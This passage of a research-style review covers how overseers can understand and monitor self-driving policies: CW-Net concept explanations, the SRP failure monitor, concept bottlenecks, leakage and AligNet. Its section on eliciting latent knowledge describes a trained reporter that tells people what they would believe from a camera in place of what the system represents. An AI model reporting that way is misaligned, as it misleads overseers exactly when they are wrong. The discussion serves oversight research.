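If 100 of 2,000 scenes contained a stopped vehicle ahead, a classifier with CW-Net's average precision and recall would detect 77 of them and give about 258 false alarms. The chance of a stopped vehicle would be 23 per cent when the concept was active and 1.4 per cent when it was inactive, compared with 5 per cent overall. An overseer would get more reliable information about what was on the road by looking at it directly.

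Kenny and colleagues reply that inaccurate concepts can be especially useful, because an overseer wants to know how the planner represents the road, including when the planner is wrong. If the classifier can't separate red lights from green ones, that may be because the planner can't either. The argument is stronger for their main design, in which the scoring layer receives only the concept values, so information the classifier doesn't pass on can't affect the choice of path.

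The names are harder to trust than the values. Training rewarded the classifier both for matching the labels and for passing on any information that helped pick the original planner's path, so the value called "approaching stopped vehicle" may also contain other information. CW-Net's results make this likely. It reproduced the original driving almost exactly from eight or ten numbers per path, which would be surprising if those numbers held only the named concepts, most of which it identified poorly. The display can therefore correctly show that a certain value made the car brake but mislead people about what that value represents.

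To test whether the "approaching stopped vehicle" value caused the stops, researchers could set it to zero at the place where the car kept stopping. If the car then drove on, that would show the value was the cause. To check whether the name fits, they could collect the scenes that activate the value most and ask experienced drivers what the scenes have in common.

A low value is ambiguous too. Because the F1 score for "close to cyclist" was near zero, its value would probably have stayed low in front of a cyclist whether the planner lacked the information or encoded it in a form the classifier couldn't detect. The driver was right to be more cautious in either case, but an engineer would need the later analysis to know what to repair.

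Drivers also have to interpret the percentages. In later work, the researchers counted "close to another vehicle" as active only above 94 per cent, but used a threshold of 50 per cent for "approaching stopped vehicle" and for pedestrians. A driver who took 90 per cent as a strong signal for every concept would therefore be wrong about "close to another vehicle". The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports, citing the project's website, that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that displays in ordinary cars would have to avoid distracting people.

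None of CW-Net's concepts covers potential hazards. In clip B (the same van with nobody behind it), "close to another vehicle" would become active if the car passed within 3 metres of the van, but it would also do so in a traffic jam, so an overseer could not tell from the display whether the planner treated the van as something that might hide a person.

### Whether the explanations help people predict the car

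Kenny and colleagues also tested the explanations in two online studies. In the first, nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched videos of the three events from the track. They chose between two reasons for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if something changed, for example if the cone were removed. They then watched each video again with the concept display and answered the same questions. Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others moved towards the right reason, and people who did so also tended to predict better. But the study had no comparison group, and with only two reasons to choose from, many people would probably favour whichever one the display seemed to support, whether or not the display was accurate.

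The second study did have a comparison group. The researchers recorded CW-Net's values while a person drove the car around Las Vegas, then chose six surprising moments and six ordinary ones. Of the 99 people in the final analysis, 51 saw the concept values and 48 saw the car's speed and steering. After each clip, they answered questions about what information the car was receiving, why it behaved as it did, and what it would do if the situation changed. The table gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations, where positive numbers mean the group that saw the concept values did better.

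| Question | Surprising moments | Ordinary moments |
|---|---|---|
| What is the car receiving? | +1.29 | +0.09 |
| Why is it doing that? | +1.00 | −0.51 |
| What would it do if...? | +0.61 | −0.14 |

The last question is the most relevant to an overseer, and the gain of 0.61 is substantial, although the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.20 to 1.01. The larger gains on the first two questions are less impressive, because a display that names concepts nearly states the answers. A person was also driving in these recordings, so the planner's reasons did not determine how the car moved.

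Kenny and colleagues conclude that the explanations did no significant harm in ordinary moments, but the −0.51 deserves more attention. With groups of this size, it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01, which was no longer significant only after a correction for testing several results at once. People who saw the concepts may have understood ordinary driving less well, perhaps because they read meaning into values that changed for no good reason. That would matter for supervision because ordinary driving is most of what an overseer watches.

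MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* suggests that a driver who knew about the cyclist problem could slow down or take over sooner. That is plausible, and the driver on the track did slow down. But the online studies measured what people understood from videos when they had time to think, and it is still unclear whether a display like this helps drivers intervene in time.

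### Predicting failures without human categories

An overseer who only needs to know when to pay attention may not need named concepts. The Structured Representation Probe (SRP), by Liang and colleagues, learns what a policy's activity looks like shortly before a failure and raises an alarm when similar activity appears.

The policies it monitors keep separate lists of numbers for other road users, for the car itself and for parts of the road. For each item x of type s, SRP computes a risk score

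ℓ = w_s·x + b_s,

with different weights for each type, and then combines the scores of all N items as

g = τ log[(1/N) Σ exp(ℓ/τ)].

The probability of failure is σ(g), and τ is normally 1. The formula keeps many harmless items from masking a dangerous one. If 99 items score −4 and one scores +4, averaging the scores would give a failure probability of 2 per cent, while SRP's formula gives 36 per cent.

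Liang and colleagues compared SRP with several other monitors in simulation. Temporal consistency, which checks for abrupt changes in the car's plans and controls, performed best overall. An alarm in Tempe might have checked for changing labels in a similar way. The table shows how well each monitor ranked moments by risk (ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance), the share of failures it warned of, and its average warning time, counting missed failures as zero. For the last two columns, the researchers set each alarm to sound in at most 5 per cent of safe moments.

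| Policy | Monitor | ROC-AUC | Failures with a warning | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | SRP | 0.833 | 50% | 0.70 s |
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 0.715 | 51% | 0.63 s |
| UniAD | SRP | 0.868 | 73% | 1.12 s |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 0.751 | 57% | 0.77 s |
| VAD | SRP | 0.853 | 71% | 1.23 s |
| VAD | Temporal consistency | 0.810 | 72% | 1.16 s |

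SRP ranked moments better than the simpler monitor, temporal consistency, for all three policies, but on DriveTransformer and VAD the two warned of about the same share of failures. The researchers had set these alarms using the test drives themselves, which nobody could do in advance. When they fixed the settings beforehand on other drives, temporal consistency warned of 60 per cent of DriveTransformer's failures and SRP only 44 per cent. SRP kept its lead on the other two policies.

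Even with the better figures, a safety driver would find the alarm hard to use. An alarm that sounds in 5 per cent of safe moments would be on for about three minutes in every hour of safe driving, and people learn to ignore alarms like that. When SRP did warn of a DriveTransformer failure, it gave about 1.4 seconds' notice on average. At 30 mph, a driver heading for a stationary obstacle would have to start braking hard within about 0.6 seconds of such a warning, which is quicker than most people could manage. The alarm would be more useful for slowing the car automatically or for picking out recordings for engineers to study.

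SRP also doesn't identify what caused its alarms. It can indicate whether the risk came mostly from other road users, the road or the car itself, but Liang and colleagues caution against treating those scores as causes. For DriveTransformer, the representation of the car itself mattered most. Without it, the share of failures with a warning fell from 50 to 31 per cent, and a probe that used only this representation gave almost as much warning as the full version. SRP may therefore be detecting mainly that the car is in trouble, with little information about the hazard. That is enough to alert an overseer, but to fix the policy, an engineer still has to find out which category was missing, merged or late.

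### Eliciting latent knowledge

People could detect CW-Net's mistakes because they could see that there was no stopped vehicle ahead. A translation of a policy's activity is harder to check when the policy has information that people lack. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center described this problem in the 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

In one example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system may represent the theft internally, because it has to predict the results of its actions, but the people would see nothing wrong. So they train a second system, the reporter, to read the first one's activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train the reporter only on cases where they think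 they know the answer.

Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. One translates what the first system represents, and the other works out what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when people are mistaken, which is when an honest answer matters most. If some of the training labels are mistaken, training will favour the second reporter.

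The same thing could happen in driving. Suppose a car's laser sensor picks up a pair of feet beneath the parked van, where no camera can see them. People labeling the clip from video would write that nobody is there. Scored against their labels, a probe that reads the policy's representation of the feet would be marked wrong, while one that predicts what people would say from the video would be marked right. Labels from experienced drivers are right for testing whether a policy has the drivers' category, but a probe trained on them is less suitable as a warning system because it may learn to repeat the drivers' opinion.

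Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered ways to favour the honest reporter, such as penalising complicated or slow reporters, since imitating a person should take more work than reading out an answer. They could imagine a way for each proposal to fail. If the system's categories are very different from people's, translating them could be more complicated than predicting what a person would say. How hard the problem is therefore depends partly on how much the categories differ.

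Supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis answer that if capable systems and people arrive at mostly the same categories, the honest translation will be short and a simple probe will probably find it. This is more plausible for "there is a person behind the van" than for a feature with no human counterpart. The evidence from driving policies is not strong enough to rely on it, because probes did poorly at reading the future positions of other vehicles.

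Another reply is that a method can be useful without working in every imaginable case. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*). When a model gave the wrong answer, linear probes could usually recover the right one, particularly in the middle layers. But this is an easier problem than the diamond, because the researchers had put the errors there themselves and knew the right answers.

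In driving, unlike in the vault, researchers can often find out the truth by other means. In a simulator they decide who is standing behind each van, so they can label clips by what is there instead of by what a person would see. A probe that imitated human viewers would then fail whenever the pedestrian was out of sight. On real roads, they can wait to see who walks out and then correct the labels on the earlier frames, but the labels would still miss anyone who stayed behind the van.

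## Bringing the policy's and the supervisors' categories together

When engineers find a harmful mismatch, they can change the policy or change what its overseers know. They have four main options.

| Option | What it involves | Main attraction | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in expert concepts | The policy chooses its action from a list of named concepts | Overseers can read the concepts and correct them | The named values may carry other information |
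| Shape the representation | Extra training moves scenes closer together if people group them | Nobody has to name the categories | The policy may copy people's mistakes |
| Translate afterwards | A separate tool names the features of a finished policy | The policy can drive as it did before | The names may be wrong |
| Teach the overseers | People learn to recognise the policy's own categories | The policy keeps any category that is better than the human one | The next version may have different categories |

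Kenny and colleagues translated afterwards by fitting CW-Net to a finished planner, as did Motzkus and Bernhard by training sparse autoencoders.

### How a concept bottleneck works

A concept bottleneck model makes each decision in two steps. If x is what it observes, then

c = g(x)

y = f(c).

The encoder g scores a list of named concepts, and f computes the action from those scores alone. In clip B (the parked van with nobody behind it), g might give 0.9 for "someone could emerge unseen" and 0.1 for "pedestrian in the road", and f might output 20 mph. If g gives a hedge with a concealed driveway only 0.1 for the first concept, an overseer can raise the score to 1, and f will recalculate the speed.

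Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, describe three ways to train such a model. Engineers can train g and f separately on labelled examples, train g first and then train f on its scores, or train both together. Training them together usually means minimising

error in the action + λ × error in the concepts,

where a small λ favours good actions over accurate concepts.

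Bogani and colleagues also tested whether these models help people make decisions. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In another, 342 people tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. The table shows how often they were right.

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
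| The same, with controls for changing the concepts | 83% | 83% |

On average, people who saw the model's concepts as well as its answer did little better than people who saw only the answer. But when the model was wrong about an email, which is when an overseer most needs help, those who saw the concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the answer.

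The controls were less useful. About a third of the people who had them never used them. Those who did scored 86 per cent on the sparrows, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The controls made no difference for emails. A safety driver would have no time to edit concept scores at 30 mph, so such corrections are more realistic for a test engineer replaying a drive.

### An early bottleneck for driving

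Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, built a concept bottleneck from 643 short descriptions of traffic scenes, which came from the language model GPT-3.5 and from captions in a public collection of drives. The researchers used CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space, to score how well each description fitted each video frame. A transformer then used the sequence of scores to predict the car's steering angle or its distance from the vehicle ahead. They tested these predictions only on recordings, without having the model drive a car.

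The table compares its average errors with those of models that used ordinary image features. Distances are in metres.

| Features and predictor | Motorway steering | Motorway distance | City steering | City distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 643 concepts, Longformer | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |
| CLIP, Longformer | 0.03 | 7.95 | 0.57 | 5.46 |
| ResNet, Longformer | 0.03 | 3.79 | 5.87 | 26.5 |
| ResNet, GapFormer | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

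With the same predictor (Longformer), the concepts gave better distance predictions than CLIP or ResNet features, but mostly worse steering. The GapFormer model beat the concept model on all four measures. Using only 100 randomly chosen descriptions cut the motorway distance error to 0.22 metres and improved steering. Using 300 was worse than using 100. Many of the descriptions were near-duplicates, which may be why a longer list didn't help.

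This design is probably not much of a bottleneck. CLIP summarises a picture in 512 numbers, and 643 similarity scores are usually enough to reconstruct nearly all of that summary. The transformer also receives the car's recent speed, steering and distance from the vehicle ahead, none of which pass through the concepts. It could predict the next distance largely by extrapolating from the previous ones, as in the copycat problem.

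The concepts therefore describe how the scene looks more than they explain why the model made its prediction, and the descriptions are not always accurate. When crowdworkers checked the top three concepts for short videos, they judged all three correct in only about a fifth of their ratings.

None of the descriptions came from experiments with experienced drivers. Those from GPT-3.5 produced smaller distance errors than the human captions, but people wrote those captions to describe scenes. Asking drivers what might happen next could have produced a more useful list.

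### Leakage

Even when f receives only concept scores, the scores can carry information that their names don't describe. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose the label for "someone could emerge unseen" is 1 whenever a van hides part of the pavement. The encoder could output 0.7 on a dry road and 0.9 on a wet one, and both would count as "yes". If f learns to brake earlier at 0.9, it is also using the score to tell that the road is wet.

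This can make corrections harmful. An overseer who raises the score for a hedge from 0.1 to 1 means "someone could be there", but f may respond as if the road were extremely wet. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that correcting several concepts at once sometimes increased the error of image classifiers, which it attributes to leaked information. Models with an added penalty on surplus information benefited more from corrections, but on a dataset where little information leaked, all the models responded to them about equally well.

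Rounding each score to 0 or 1 greatly reduces the information the scores can carry. Ten yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most 1,024 situations, while ten scores with two decimal places can distinguish about 10²⁰. But a policy restricted this way may drive badly if the list of concepts leaves out something important. A more transparent compromise is to give the policy a separate, unnamed channel and show overseers how much each decision depended on it.

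A team can check for leakage by replacing the policy's concept scores with the true labels in simulation. If the policy then drives much worse, it was probably relying on something the labels leave out. The team can also force one concept to a fixed value and see how the policy's behaviour changes. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) did this with a team of game-playing agents that normally won every game. Forcing any of three concepts to 0 cut the win rate to 10 per cent or less, and forcing them to 1 cut it to between 30 and 70 per cent. Each result comes from only ten games, but the agents clearly depended on those values. The win rates don't establish what the values mean, though. If "someone could emerge unseen" is the right name for a concept, setting it to 1 on a clear road should make the car slow down, and a swerve would be evidence that the name is wrong.

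Potential hazards are hard for concept bottlenecks to handle. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a thesis, notes that most work on these bottlenecks assumes that concepts are easy to perceive. Even when a van is in plain view, the possibility of a person behind it has to be inferred.

### Choosing concepts and paying for them

A bottleneck treats two scenes as identical if they have the same concept values, so it is a form of state abstraction. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, use this to choose concepts automatically. For each pair of merged scenes, they find the action whose value differs most between the two. If ε is the largest such difference across all merged pairs, then

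lost reward ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)²,

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Their method looks for the set of concepts that makes ε small.

With the invented costs used earlier, holding speed costs 4 units beside the van near the school and 0 on the motorway, while easing off costs 2 in both places. A list of concepts that merges the two scenes has an ε of at least 4. If γ is 0.9, the formula gives an upper limit of at least 800 units on the loss, but holding speed past the school costs only 2 more than easing off. The formula is therefore more useful for ranking concepts than for predicting performance.

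The ranking can undervalue hidden hazards because merging the two scenes barely affects ε when accidents are very rare. The method may therefore drop the concept "someone could emerge unseen" unless engineers include it by hand or give serious accidents much more weight.

Raman and colleagues tested the method in simple games and a simulation of insulin dosing. On a scale from 0 to 100, policies balancing a pole with only two concepts scored at most 38. Policies reached 77 with three concepts that were each 95 per cent accurate, but none scored above 43 when the concepts were only 85 per cent accurate. CW-Net's concepts were far less accurate than that, which is another reason to suspect that its good driving depended on leaked information.

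Corrections also helped more when the concepts were well chosen. When the researchers corrected a random half of the concepts, policies using the selected concepts scored 87 per cent higher than the best alternative in a maze-like game, but only 0.5 per cent higher in a boxing game.

Some bottlenecks do not seem to reduce performance. *Prism* (2026) found no measurable loss when it added one to Go-playing agents. But the agent won every game against GNU Go, a fairly weak program, so those games could not have revealed a small loss. Removing one concept, which was active in 15.4 per cent of positions, cut the win rate to 51.8 per cent, while removing most of the others lowered it by less than 5 points, so an overseer of such an agent could concentrate on a handful of concepts.

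### Training on odd-one-out judgements

Shaping the representation directly doesn't require a list of categories. People see three scenes and choose the odd one out, and training then moves the other two closer together in the model's representation. In *Aligning Video Models with Human Social Judgments via Behavior-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Garcia and Isik (2025) used this method with three-second videos of people interacting. They collected 49,484 judgements from 245 people on 250 videos.

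If a person pairs videos i and j and leaves out k, the triplet loss is

max(0, d(i, j) − d(i, k) + 0.2),

where d is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two representations. Suppose an experienced driver pairs clips A and B and leaves out D, the clear motorway. If the policy has d(A, B) = 0.6 and d(A, D) = 0.5, the loss is 0.3. If training changes the distances to 0.3 and 0.7, the loss is 0 and this judgement no longer affects the policy.

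Garcia and Isik added a second loss, the negative of the correlation between the model's distances and people's distances across a sample of videos, which in effect trains the model to raise its RSA score. The triplet loss corrects individual comparisons, and the RSA loss adjusts the overall arrangement. Using both worked better than using either alone.

The training changed fewer than 2 per cent of the model's parameters. On 50 videos left out of training, the variance it explained in people's judgements rose by 58 per cent, from 0.102 to about 0.16. The best language model, given captions of the videos, explained 0.134. Linear probes also predicted more accurately how positive an interaction was and whether one person dominated, although the model had not been trained on those labels.

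The model's ability to recognise actions, such as sports, hardly changed (95.75 per cent before and 95.70 after). Garcia and Isik reasonably take this as a sign that the training did no harm. It also means a model can regroup its inputs without getting better at its original task. Similar training might therefore leave a policy's driving unchanged.

### AligNet

Human judgements are expensive, so AligNet uses a small set of them to generate a much larger one. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, describe the method, and Google DeepMind (2025) announced its publication in *Nature*. It has three steps:

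1. The researchers learn weights that make a large vision model, the teacher, agree with human odd-one-out choices. Its agreement rose from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent, where the noise ceiling was 66.7.
2. The teacher judges 10 million sets of three photographs that no person has compared.
3. Other models, the students, learn to reproduce the teacher's judgements, with a penalty for moving too far from their original parameters.

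The students learn probabilities instead of single answers. If p is the teacher's probability for each of the three possible pairs and q is the student's, the loss is Σ p log(p/q). Suppose the teacher gives 0.7 to pairing A with B, 0.1 to A with D and 0.2 to B with D. A student that gives 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 has a loss of 0.63, and one that matches the teacher has a loss of 0. This suits driving because experienced drivers disagree, and the policy can learn that 70 per cent of them would pair A with B.

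The researchers tested the students on new judgements from 473 people. The table shows how often the models agreed with the majority choice when the three pictures came from very different categories. It includes students that copied the teacher before it was adjusted to human choices, and models whose representations the researchers only reweighted.

| Model and original training | Original | Copying the unadjusted teacher | Reweighting only | AligNet |
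|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, labelled photographs | 36.1% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 67.7% |
| DINOv2, unlabelled pictures | 57.4% | 49.4% | 66.1% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP, captioned pictures | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.2% | 68.5% |

Nearly two-thirds of ViT-B's improvement came from copying a better model, without any human judgements. For SigLIP, reweighting produced almost all of the improvement, so the model already contained the information behind people's choices. A team working on a driving policy should therefore try reweighting before retraining, and include an unadjusted teacher as a control.

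The gains were smaller when all three pictures came from the same category, and these finer distinctions matter more for driving. ViT-B rose from 46 to 60 per cent, but copying the unadjusted teacher had already brought it to 57.

### Learning what matters from people in robotics

Robotics researchers have used similar methods. In *SIRL* (2023), Andreea Bobu and colleagues asked people which robot movements were similar, and used the answers to learn a representation before teaching the robot what those people preferred. They assumed that two movements seem similar to a person if they match in the ways that person cares about, even if the robot's joints move differently.

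In the earlier *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), Bobu and colleagues let people teach a robot a single missing feature. A person guides the robot from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to far away from it. The robot learns to give the feature a value that decreases along the path. An experienced driver could similarly order road clips from a narrow gap between parked vans to an open street, which would capture degrees of danger that a yes-or-no label misses.

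### Do human-like representations perform better?

AligNet's students mostly improved at other tasks. When they learned new categories from one example each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases. On photographs chosen because they fool vision models, it rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points. But SigLIP models became slightly worse at recognising corrupted pictures and artistic renditions. The teacher model also improved on one set of tests after training on its own adjusted judgements, which suggests that the students benefited from the human contribution and not only from a better model.

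The relationship may not be a straight line. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, imagine a teacher who describes a new object by comparing it with familiar ones, and a student who disagrees with a share ε of such comparisons. The number of comparisons the student needs is proportional to

1 / [1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)].

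A student who disagrees 10 per cent of the time needs about 1.9 times as many answers as one who always agrees, and a student who disagrees 30 per cent of the time needs 8.4 times as many. At 50 per cent, no number of answers is enough. Above 50 per cent, the number needed falls again, because a student who nearly always disagrees can reverse every answer.

They then compared 491 vision models with human similarity judgements and found the predicted U shape. On photographs that fool vision models, the five models most like people scored an average of 59.9 per cent, the five nearest the middle 10.3 per cent, and the five least like people 30.9 per cent.

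The theory explains the good results of the least human-like models less well than it seems to. It predicts success for models that reverse people's judgements, but a model whose categories are merely unrelated to people's should agree with them about half the time and do worst. The good results of the least human-like models may also depend a lot on particular designs. All the models in one family, BEiT, were very unlike people and learned well from few examples. The researchers also didn't follow any model as it became more human-like, so the U shape doesn't show that a policy would get worse before it got better. AligNet did change individual models in this way, and most of them improved.

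Sucholutsky and Griffiths also found weaker effects for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the pictures used to measure agreement. They expect human representations to help little in fields such as protein folding, where people have no particular skill. People are good at driving, but a policy may have sensors they lack.

There is little evidence from control tasks. Nobody appears to have trained a driving policy on experienced drivers' groupings and then measured its driving. The bottleneck studies mostly show how much performance a policy can keep with a bottleneck, and emphasizing the parts of the image where people looked barely improved the better models' accident predictions. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn made a driving policy's features easier to interpret and report fewer infractions in simulation. Their extra loss rewards features for responding to different parts of the image and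 uses no human categories, so a policy can become safer and easier to interpret without copying how people categorize. For now, the best reason to bring a driving policy's categories closer to experts' is to make the policy easier to supervise.

### Copying people's mistakes

Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgements contain flaws and contradictions, so perfect agreement may not be desirable. AligNet and the social-video study both used people recruited online. A similar sample of drivers would include many who sort scenes by what happened, and a policy trained on their choices could learn to group clip B with the empty motorway. Experienced drivers are also an imperfect standard, as the study of tram drivers showed, so the judgements should come from people with good safety records as well as experience.

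### Teaching people the policy's categories

If the policy's category is better than the human one, training it away would be a mistake. Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves became better at predicting them, although that experiment had no control group. Bogani and colleagues describe a more relevant design by Das and colleagues, in which people played a game unaided, then with concept-based explanations, then unaided again. The explanations improved their later play, but each group had only 15 people.

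A trainer could teach safety drivers with pairs of clips that look alike to a person but that the policy treats differently. The trainer would then ask the drivers to predict the car's speed in new clips, and compare their predictions with those of drivers who had spent the same time watching ordinary drives. The trained drivers would need another test whenever the policy changed, because retraining it may move the boundaries they have learned.

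### Choosing among the options

A team could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the prediction that overseers get wrong, such as "the car will slow for any place that could hide a person", and check whether the error is dangerous. If a simple speed limit near such places would solve the problem, use that.
2. Test for the concept with matched clips. If neither probes nor interventions find it in any layer, add training examples in which it changes the right action. Consider a concept bottleneck if overseers also need to read or correct the concept.
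3. If the concept is readable but has little effect on driving, retrain the part of the policy that chooses the path. ReCogDrive improved greatly after brief retraining of this kind. Use similarity judgements if the policy also groups scenes badly and nobody can name the category precisely.
4. If the policy uses the concept well but overseers can't tell, translate it afterwards and confirm the name by intervening.
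5. If the policy's category differs from the experts' and leads to safer driving across many varied tests, keep it and teach it to the overseers.
6. Compare the changed policy with the original at the same average speed, in new locations and with kinds of obstruction left out of training. Then have overseers predict what it will do in new clips. If their predictions haven't improved, the change hasn't made the policy easier to supervise, however closely its representation now matches theirs.
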